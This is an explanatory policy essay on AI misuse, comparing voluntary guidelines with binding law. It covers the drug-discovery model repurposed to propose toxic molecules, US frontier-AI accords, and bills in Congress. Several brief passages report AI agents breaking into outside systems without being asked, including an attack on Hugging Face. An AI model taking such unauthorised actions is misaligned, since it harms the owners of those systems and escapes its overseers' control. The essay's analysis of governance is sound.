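# AI misuse and the gap between ethical guidelines and enforceable prevention

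## What misuse, guidelines and enforcement mean

AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to cause harm or break the law. It includes fraud with a cloned voice, fake sexual images of a real person, and help with building a weapon. Governments, companies and professional bodies have responded mostly with ethical guidelines that call for developers to prevent harmful uses of their systems. Few of these guidelines assign anyone to check compliance, and few set penalties. A smaller and mostly newer body of law does both. There is ongoing disagreement in AI governance about how far law should take over from guidelines, and at what point it should apply between the design of a system and the harm somebody does with it.

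### One case and the rules that applied to it

In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, to a conference on new science and the weapons treaties. The organisers wanted to hear how AI that designs medicines might be misused. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their team at the company already had a model that proposed new molecules and marked down those likely to be toxic. As a thought experiment, they reversed the scoring to favour toxicity. According to Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the model produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in less than six hours. The team did not make any of them.

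The write-up appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. In *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), King's College London presented it as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs. The work was unsettling partly because it was so ordinary. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," Urbina said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

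Chemists already had many ethical codes at the time. Six years earlier, Amir Imani had described 142 of them to a meeting of experts, according to the *Hague Ethical Guidelines 2nd Workshop Report* from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. That meeting helped to produce the code most relevant to this case, the OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines*, under which chemists should "work to prevent any misuse of chemicals, scientific knowledge, tools and technologies", and a model that designs molecules is plainly one of those tools.

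It is less clear whom the guidelines address. They define a chemistry practitioner as anyone trained in chemistry, plus others who deal with or handle chemicals. Read literally, this excludes a programmer who has no chemistry training and works only on a computer. In the article that Ekins reproduces, Urbina's team similarly recall being vaguely aware of security worries about toxic chemicals but assuming that these did not concern people who worked on computers.

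The guidelines also did not bind the people they addressed. They provide for no inspections or penalties, and the OPCW's brochure *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* (2025) describes them as "not a one-size-fits-all rulebook" but as elements for others to build into their own codes. Signing up is easy, too. The OPCW (2022) announced the endorsement of a trade association for more than 1,300 chemical distributors, which gave as its reason that the guidelines overlapped with a programme it already ran.

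Binding law also applied. The Chemical Weapons Convention commits 193 countries never to develop chemical weapons and requires each to write that ban into its own law. In the United States, the U.S. Code's section on *Prohibited activities* makes it a crime to knowingly develop a chemical weapon, or to attempt or conspire to do so. Offenders can be imprisoned for any term of years, or sentenced to death or life imprisonment if the act kills someone, and the Attorney General can also sue for up to $100,000 per violation. A list of chemical structures on a server is probably not yet a chemical weapon, but a team that planned to produce the chemicals would risk a conspiracy charge before making any, if someone discovered the plan.

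The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on states' declarations and inspections of facilities, but as Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* points out, anyone can design molecules on a computer without a laboratory to inspect. Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) accept much of this. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they warn that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give only a partial picture once customers can combine design software with remotely operated laboratories. They also note that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

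People outside the company checked the experiment voluntarily, and only after it had been run. According to Ekins, Spiez Laboratory reviewed the article before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut details beyond those the authors had already withheld. These checks affected what the public could read, but nobody outside the company had to approve the run itself. A team with bad intentions would have been very unlikely to send its results to a journal.

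None of the guidelines would have stopped a malicious team, though they might have helped an honest one. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) describes the conference hosts' experience that researchers' intentions are less often the problem than their ignorance that anyone could use the work to cause harm. A code of conduct can make researchers aware of that risk, but it does very little to stop someone who has read it and still wants to cause harm.

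Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, describe a chain of barriers between a person's intent and the harm, running from the choice of a method through design, manufacture and testing to use. The experiment by Urbina's team got past one of these barriers, on paper. Brackmann and colleagues add that an attacker would find the known agents easier than new ones, and von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, thought the alarm unreasonable. This doesn't settle whether a danger at that stage can justify a rule, but the chain does show that a rule could act at several points before anyone is hurt, starting with the work at the computer.

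### Misuse and its neighbours

Strictly speaking, Urbina's team did not misuse anything. They intended no harm, and nobody has accused them of breaking a law. They produced evidence of a hypothetical misuse, meaning one that is plausible or has been shown in a test but has no known real cases.

Misuse is defined by purpose because little in the technology itself separates it from legitimate use. The same model, used with the same skills, can produce medicines or poisons. The same problem arose long ago in chemical weapons law. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as quoted by ASSET, a European project on science in society, counts toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", so long as the types and quantities fit the purpose.

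In AI misuse, a person wants the harmful or unlawful result. If a chemist trusts a model's prediction and ends up with a compound far more toxic than expected, that is an accident. If a company gives an innocent research task to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, and the agent orders a dangerous substance that no one asked for, that is misbehaviour by the system. The remedy for misbehaviour lies mainly in how the developer trains and tests the system. Some writers define misuse more broadly. The OPCW's advisers, for example, include inadvertent mistakes and lack of expertise, which suits an organisation that wants to notice every dangerous event, whatever the cause. The narrow definition works better for questions of enforcement, because the threat of prison may deter someone planning harm but can't prevent an honest error. Reckless users fall between these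 two cases, and no definition classifies them cleanly.

An ethical guideline is a published statement of how people should build or use AI. The people it addresses are free to ignore it. Soft law is the broader category of guidelines, pledges, codes and standards that set expectations but that no court or agency can directly enforce. A binding rule is a duty that a court, an agency or a funder can enforce against someone who breaks it. Funders are included because they can withdraw their money. Enforceable prevention is a binding rule that applies before harm occurs, with someone to check compliance and a penalty for breaking it.

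Hardening turns the content of a guideline into a binding rule. According to a footnote in the OPCW's guidelines, codes range from aspirational texts such as the Hippocratic Oath to ones that an employer can enforce as terms of employment, which suggests a modest form of hardening. If a drug company copied the guidelines word for word into its employment contracts, a chemist who ignored them could lose their job.

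### Degrees of bindingness

The division between binding and non-binding is convenient but rather crude. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) replaced it with three scales, devised for agreements between states. Each can vary from weak to strong independently of the other two.

*Obligation* is the degree to which a commitment legally binds someone, so that a breach can lead to legal claims and remedies. Unconditional duties rank highest on this scale. Recommendations and guidelines rank second lowest, just above texts whose drafters expressly deny any intent to be bound.

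*Precision* is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Drivers know in advance what "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" forbids, whereas a court has to decide afterwards what counts as driving "recklessly". Vague rules can work well where such a court exists. Abbott and colleagues observe that where there is none, the actors the rule should govern usually interpret it themselves. They had governments in mind, but the point also applies to a company that decides for itself whether its product is "responsible".

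*Delegation* is the authority that the parties give someone else, typically a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

An American statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on obligation, precision and delegation. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost nothing. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons differ in delegation. Both ban a whole class of weapon, but as Brackmann and colleagues point out, only the chemical one has a verification regime, run by the OPCW. The Hague Ethical Guidelines score low on all three scales.

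Because form and content are separate, a non-binding declaration can have the same substance as a treaty, which makes it possible to harden the declaration into binding law later. Abbott and colleagues cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, an aspirational text whose ideas later reappeared in a binding covenant, and the World Bank's internal environmental policies, which become legally binding once the bank writes them into a loan agreement. They also warn against assuming that regimes always become more legally binding over time. Some stay the same for decades, and the international monetary regime became less binding when it moved from fixed to floating exchange rates.

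The scheme omits two things that matter a good deal for misuse. The first is compliance, which its inventors left out so that others could test whether legal form changes behaviour. The scheme also doesn't cover timing, so a law can score high on all three scales and still take effect only after the harm is done.

### Five questions for any instrument

Five questions cover both the scheme and what it leaves out. Whom does the instrument bind? What exactly does it require of them? Who checks compliance? What are the consequences of a breach? Does it apply before harm occurs?

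A typical AI principle is that AI should do no harm. It appears in the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted the text in 2021, according to the OPCW's advisers. An example of an ordinary binding rule is a drug licence, such as the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted in May 2026 for the breast cancer drug vepdegestrant (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*). A third example is the US crime of developing a chemical weapon.

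| | "Do no harm" as an AI principle | Chemical weapons crime (US) | Drug licence (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | No one; it is a recommendation | Any person within US jurisdiction | Any company that wants to market the drug |
| To what exactly? | Avoiding harm, with no threshold | Not knowingly developing, making, holding or using a chemical weapon | Marketing the drug only for the uses on the licence |
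| Who checks? | No one with power to compel an answer | Investigators, once they suspect something | The FDA, which reviews the trial evidence |
| What does a breach cost? | Criticism, perhaps | Prison, fines, civil penalties | Seizure of stock, court orders, prosecution |
| Does it act before the harm? | Only if the reader chooses to comply | By deterrence, or by injunction against a known plot | Yes, before the first sale |

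The outer columns differ mostly in who has to act first. A drug company may not sell a product until it has satisfied the regulator, so delay and doubt keep the product off the market. Under the AI principle, a developer may release a model at any time, and anyone who objects has to make the case afterwards, with no designated body to hear it. The middle column shows that a binding rule isn't necessarily preventive. Few laws carry heavier penalties than the ban on chemical weapons, but the section that creates the crime doesn't require any checks in advance.

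The comparison with drugs is limited, however, because licensing mainly protects patients from bad products. It does much less to stop a buyer from poisoning someone with a properly made drug, so legislators rely on prescriptions, controlled-substance rules and criminal law to prevent that. AI misuse is largely a problem of people using a working product to do harm, which is one reason people who agree that guidelines are too weak can still disagree about what should replace them.

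Ekins lists a wide range of proposals, starting with learning from The Hague Ethical Guidelines, then waiting lists and other limits on who can use a model, and finally regulation of software. A separate line after the list reads, "Self regulation, anyone?"

Most proposals for dealing with AI misuse take one of four positions. The first is to start with voluntary guidelines, so that developers and professions can work out good practice before legislators write any of it into law. The second is to impose binding duties on developers to test and safeguard their systems before release, overseen by a body that can penalise them. The third is to seek punishment and compensation after harm has occurred, from the person who did it and in some cases from the company whose system made it possible. The fourth is to control access to dangerous tools and materials and check who uses them.

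## The case for starting with voluntary guidelines

Supporters of starting with voluntary guidelines differ more on what should follow. Gary Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, who have studied soft law together at Arizona State University, expect binding rules to arrive piece by piece and want to rely on guidelines until then. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would keep new rules light. The Trump administration has based its policy on two voluntary instruments, and the president still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

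Supporters of starting with voluntary guidelines still want misuse punished. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock associate the libertarian version of this position with the writer Adam Thierer, and describe it as enforcing existing laws and having government help industry regulate itself. Fraud and hacking remain crimes whether or not the offender uses AI. The dispute is over what more governments should do.

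### Why begin with guidelines

The usual argument for starting with voluntary guidelines is that they can be adopted quickly. In a 2021 Carnegie Council podcast, Marchant recalled a private meeting about nanotechnology at which several US agencies each said they would need about ten years to develop definitions and ways of measuring before they could regulate. Until then, they would rely on soft law and existing rules. Gutierrez added that a statute needs agreement among legislators, the executive and the affected interests, whereas almost any institution can publish a guideline.

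In a more recent example from Congress, Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. But Johnson also called consensus "elusive", which is a different problem, and voluntary guidelines avoid political deadlock mainly because people are free to ignore them.

Companies also know more about their models than officials do. Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because of their complexity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models when developers volunteer them, has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers far too small. But Congress could raise that budget, so this is an argument only about the government's present weakness. OpenAI has that expertise, yet its *A blueprint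 for a federal framework* calls for institutions capable of evaluating the most advanced models, and for democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, to set the rules.

Another worry is that early rules lock in mistakes. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". In the Washington Examiner, Cato's Juan Londoño warned against rigid rules that could stifle the technology before anyone fully understands its benefits. Marchant, who practised regulatory law in Washington for ten years, remembers rules that covered products nobody made any more but not the new ones.

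Precise rules are especially likely to become outdated in this way. California's law on frontier models covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). If a developer later produces the same dangerous abilities with less computing, the law won't cover its model until legislators change the definition. Voluntary standards can also become hard to change once thousands of firms have built their paperwork around them, but whoever wrote the standard can revise it without a legislative vote.

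Guidelines also cross borders more easily. Marchant points to technical standards bodies, whose documents a company can follow wherever it has its headquarters. He and Gutierrez compiled a database of 634 soft-law programmes on AI up to 2019 and found them in about 65 jurisdictions. Governments had written more than 40 per cent of them, so soft law is not only industry self-regulation.

Voluntary guidelines have a wide reach but little binding force. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that have no frontier developer of their own and must deal with companies they can neither license nor tax. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues treat this as a gap, and think governments could close part of it without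 waiting for an international agreement. A supporter of soft law might instead take it as a sign that guidelines can cover areas that statutes can't yet.

### Two American instruments of 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether an unreleased model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

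The partners' early access is meant to make critical infrastructure more secure. For instance, a bank or hospital network could look for security flaws in its software before criminals have the same tool. As models improve, the NSA can also move the threshold without asking Congress, which is the flexibility that supporters of soft law want.

According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days for the review, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order bars agencies from using its section on frontier models to justify compulsory licensing or approval. A separate section directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws.

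The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so the framework would not cover a model that designs toxic molecules, like the one Urbina's team tested, unless it was also good at attacking computers.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Even supporters of the voluntary approach criticized this decision, including Londoño in a Cato Institute commentary titled *Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won't Reassure Anyone*. Secrecy particularly weakens a voluntary scheme because outsiders can't shame a company for ignoring terms they have never seen.

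The second instrument is a public one, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed on 29 September 2026. (Some reports list SpaceX in place of xAI.) It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

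Part of the accord concerns models that break into systems without being asked. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had already disclosed such incidents in testing. The accord addresses misuse mostly through the first layer, since a company that monitors for chemical or biological risks may notice what a malicious customer could do with its model.

The first deadlines came in December. In a meeting with a White House task force, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

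| | Executive Order 14409 | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Federal agencies; developers choose whether to take part | No one in law; six companies have signed |
| To what exactly? | Agencies must build the tests and the framework; participating developers give up to 30 days' access | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Who checks? | The NSA and other agencies, for models that developers submit | The company's own team and board, and an auditor it hires |
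| What does a breach cost? | Nothing stated for a developer that stays away | Nothing stated |
| Does it act before the harm? | Yes, if the developer takes part | Yes, if the company keeps its word |

Both instruments do well on the last question because they apply while a company can still fix a model or hold it back, unlike the chemical weapons crime. They do badly on consequences for a breach. Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequence for a company that ignores it. The same article reports a proposal from Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, to change who oversees the checks by having the auditors report to a federal agency instead of to the company's leaders.

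Some supporters consider the document unfinished. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that "this is a start". Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, described the document as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but warned that other questions remained open.

### How a promise can acquire force

Soft law is not directly enforceable, but Gutierrez's review of earlier technologies found that voluntary programmes succeeded when companies had a reason to comply. Some feared binding rules would follow if they didn't. Others hoped to prevent such rules, as when the video-game industry created its own age ratings to avoid labels designed by Congress. Still others expected to benefit through a better reputation or some protection in court.

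Reputation is the weakest of these forces when outsiders can't see what a company does. Insurers have more leverage because they can refuse to cover a company's liability unless it follows a particular guideline. The company then has to weigh the cost of compliance against the cost of going uninsured. Marchant says insurers did this in nanotechnology while regulators were still working out definitions, and that it had a huge impact on the way many companies handled the materials.

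A regulator can also enforce a promise that no law required. If a company publicly commits to a practice and then doesn't follow it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can treat the broken promise as a deceptive business practice. This works best when somebody can check the promise, such as a claim to have hired an outside auditor. Most guidelines are imprecise, which makes enforcement harder, because a company that promises "robust internal controls" can argue that many different practices qualify. The FTC also has to be willing to act, and Duball noted that Trump did not include it when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

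Customers and suppliers can both turn a guideline into a contract term. A government that buys AI services could require its suppliers to follow the Joint Commitment and cancel the contract of any that didn't. Marchant saw companies that worried about misuse of their products impose voluntary standards on their buyers, and he suggested that AI developers might do the same. This may be the most useful approach for preventing misuse, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. It can't do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run independently.

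Most guidelines don't visibly use any of these methods. Only 31 per cent of the programmes in the Arizona State database disclosed a mechanism for implementation or enforcement, although others may have had unpublished ones. Marchant spoke of a crisis in soft law, with "too many principles and not enough implementation". The kind of guideline he argues for is still fairly rare.

### The nuclear operators' example

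The best precedent for such a guideline comes from nuclear power. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the utilities believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the industry. They also shared financial risk, because federal law requires the operators of all other reactors to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance.

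INPO inspects each plant, usually about every two years, with teams that include experienced staff from other utilities who know where to look. It keeps the reports confidential, which encourages people to speak frankly, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with their peers'. The industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's ratings into account when setting premiums, so a poor inspection costs the plant money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs this system with its power to license plants and close them.

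The regulator mattered a great deal at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Plant safety improved across the industry in the decade after Three Mile Island, but the commission also tightened its rules in those years, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO.

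AI companies suffer for one another's failures, though less than nuclear utilities do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Public pressure fell on the whole industry, and within about two months six companies were signing the Joint Commitment. But whereas most utilities in INPO's early years were regional monopolies, AI companies compete for the same customers and may gain from a rival's disgrace, and no law makes them pay for one another's accidents.

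None of the accord's four layers lets one company inspect another, though Trump said of the signatories, "They're going to be policing each other," as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, but each company chooses its own auditor. AI developers also have no mutual insurer that sets premiums based on inspection results.

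No federal agency licenses AI models, but the government has shown that it can take one off the market. The Center for American Progress reports that in June 2026 the administration applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, and forced their removal from public access. That may well make other developers more cooperative, but it's a poor substitute for the nuclear commission, whose published rules specify what an operator must do to keep its licence.

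Even if the AI industry reproduced all of INPO's conditions, they would fit misuse imperfectly. A utility has a direct interest in safety because a meltdown would destroy its own plant. When someone uses a chatbot to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner bears the loss, and the developer may never hear of it. INPO's inspectors also didn't face an opponent who studied their methods to get around them.

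### The risk of a permanent substitute

Critics fear that guidelines will replace law instead of preparing for it. Gutierrez's own findings give this fear some support, since he lists avoiding hard law among companies' reasons for adopting soft law. Third Way, which wants mandatory checks before release, argues that voluntary review can't last, even though most AI companies currently cooperate.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a detailed reply in September 2026. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, accepts the danger but argues that governments can plan for the transition. Her main example is a cybersecurity framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2016 officials rewrote the annual security audits of federal agencies to match its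 categories. A year later an executive order and a budget memo gave agencies 90 days to report on how they were implementing it, and those that did badly risked losing IT funding. Contractors followed. Several states, including Ohio and Utah, also gave organisations a legal defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security met recognised standards such as NIST's.

Liu's counterexample is the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which President Obama introduced in 2012 as a voluntary code that he said he wanted to turn into law. The draft bill of 2015 would have let the FTC enforce it. Industry called the bill excessive, privacy groups said it was full of loopholes, and no one in Congress sponsored it. Liu attributes the difference to leverage. The government controlled its own agencies' budgets and its suppliers' contracts, but had no such hold over companies like Facebook.

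She thinks AI is closer to the first case, because the government is already a major buyer and developers want its business. This is plausible for the six signatories, but much less so for a small developer that has no federal customers and releases an open-weight model, which a malicious user might well prefer. The NIST example is also weaker evidence than it might seem. Liu notes that the framework remains voluntary for private critical infrastructure as a whole, and that a president can cancel executive orders and budget memos with a signature.

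Liu herself says that the move from soft to hard law "doesn't happen naturally" and that someone has to set up the process in advance. The Joint Commitment says its measures may eventually be worth turning into law, but it sets no date for deciding and names no event that would trigger a decision. Executive Order 14409 also has no timetable for making its reviews compulsory, and an agency that wanted to require them would need authority from another source.

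## The case for binding developers before release

Only Congress can give a federal agency the power to require safety reviews, and by early December 2026 its members had made three substantial proposals for doing so. The main argument for binding rules is that AI companies compete. Preventing misuse takes staff and time and means turning some customers away, so a company that does this while its rivals don't will fall behind them, however sincere its promises.

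### Why good intentions may not be enough

A simple game with two companies shows how voluntary restraint can break down. Each company either keeps its safeguards against misuse or skips them. Each cell gives company A's profit first, then company B's, and the numbers are illustrative.

| | B keeps safeguards | B skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| **A skips them** | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

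If B keeps its safeguards, A earns 10 by doing the same and 13 by skipping them, because it can release its model sooner and refuse fewer customers. If B skips them, A earns 6 by keeping its safeguards and 8 by skipping. A earns more by skipping in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore skip and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept their safeguards.

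Good intentions help only partly. Suppose A's managers dislike enabling harm so much that skipping safeguards would feel like a loss of 4. They will keep their safeguards whatever B does, since skipping is now worth only 9 to them if B keeps its safeguards and 4 if it doesn't. But if B's managers have no such scruples, B will skip its safeguards and earn 13, while A earns 6. A then has less to spend on its next model. Its managers may also start to think the world would be safer with A in the lead than with B, which gives them a well-meaning reason to skip safeguards after all.

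A fine can give every company a reason to keep its safeguards, as scruples do for A. Its effect depends on the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. If B keeps its safeguards, A earns 10 by keeping its own and 13 minus the expected penalty by skipping them, so keeping them is more profitable only when the expected penalty is above 3. If B skips, an expected penalty above 2 is enough. Above 3, therefore, each company does best by keeping its safeguards whatever the other does. Between 2 and 3, one company complies while the other skips and accepts the occasional fine as a business expense.

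With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the fine has to exceed 15, because a fifth of 15 is 3. A fine that large is more than the 10 a company earns when both comply. If inspectors could raise the chance of detection to 60 per cent, any fine above 5 would be enough.

When the penalty is high enough, nobody pays it and each company earns 10 instead of 8. This may be one reason some developers ask for regulation. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, welcomed their requests in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He liked the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but argued that legislation was needed to make this "a requirement of all companies".

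The game leaves out a good deal. Real companies compete for years, so each might keep its safeguards for fear that dropping them would lead the other to do the same. But this works only if each can see the other's safeguards, and outsiders can't see most of them. Safeguards can also earn money, since a bank won't buy a chatbot that leaks its data. If skipping safeguards lost a company more customers than it gained, there would be no race. That is less likely with safeguards against misuse, because the victim is often not a customer.

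Events in September 2026 are a partial counterexample. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so, and paused training of its most capable models. No law required these steps, but they followed a researcher's widely publicised resignation from Anthropic and came amid new disclosures of AI agents breaching outside systems, when a company that pressed ahead would have risked its reputation. Public anger can act as a penalty, but nobody controls its size and it may fade once attention shifts.

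### From a duty to test to approval before release

The three proposals in Congress are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much developers must do before release. None is law, and in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

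A duty to test and publish is the mildest mechanism. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July 2026, with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan among the co-sponsors. The bill would require the developer of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to publish, by the day of release, a report on the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it and the results of any assessments of catastrophic risk.

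Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework explaining which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. An outside auditor would check every year whether each company had followed its framework. A company with a weak framework could still pass if the framework met the regulator's minimum requirements.

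The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Misuse counts when the model gives someone help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The rest of the definition covers models that escape control or commit serious crimes without human oversight. Fake sexual images and most voice-cloning fraud would fall outside the definition. The bill covers only general-purpose models, so it would also miss a specialised model like the one Urbina's team used to design toxic molecules.

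Requiring outside evaluators does more than a duty to test, because it makes it more likely that someone will notice a skipped safeguard. Under the July text, developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. The verifier would have access to unredacted records and to staff, and would report to the regulator and the company at the same time, at least every six months. Unlike the annual auditor, it would judge whether the safeguards were adequate, which the bill defines as the model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. That definition leaves a lot to the verifier's judgement, but the regulator could revoke its licence if models it had passed turned out to be poorly protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored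 its advice.

Anthropic has circulated a weaker version of this idea. Politico published the company's confidential draft bill on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicts evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

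The SAFE AI Act would rely less on private evaluators. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the bill on 19 November, and Maloy is so far the only Republican backer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, whereas the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards.

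A power to block a model is stronger still, because it can take away the advantage a company gains by skipping safeguards. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would last 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

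Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal judge before a model could be blocked, and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

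There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, because a government that can halt a product on its own authority can also use that power against a company it dislikes. In June the administration had forced two of Anthropic's own models off the market, and Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself from "a capricious executive branch". But the July FRONTIER Act also gives developers a hearing and a route to court, and it lets the government act before the dispute is settled, which suits an imminent danger better. An order that arrives a week after an open-weight model is released can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

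Approval before release is the strongest mechanism because the developer has to act first. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to his news release on Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the evaluations. As with a drug licence, the government wouldn't first have to catch anyone breaking a rule. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, although the president's June order kept its own reviews voluntary.

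| | Who evaluates the model? | Who can stop it, and on what evidence? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order, with prosecution if wilful |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval | No lawful release without approval |
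| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Civil penalties |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department proves an imminent risk | Contempt of court, for defying a blocking order |

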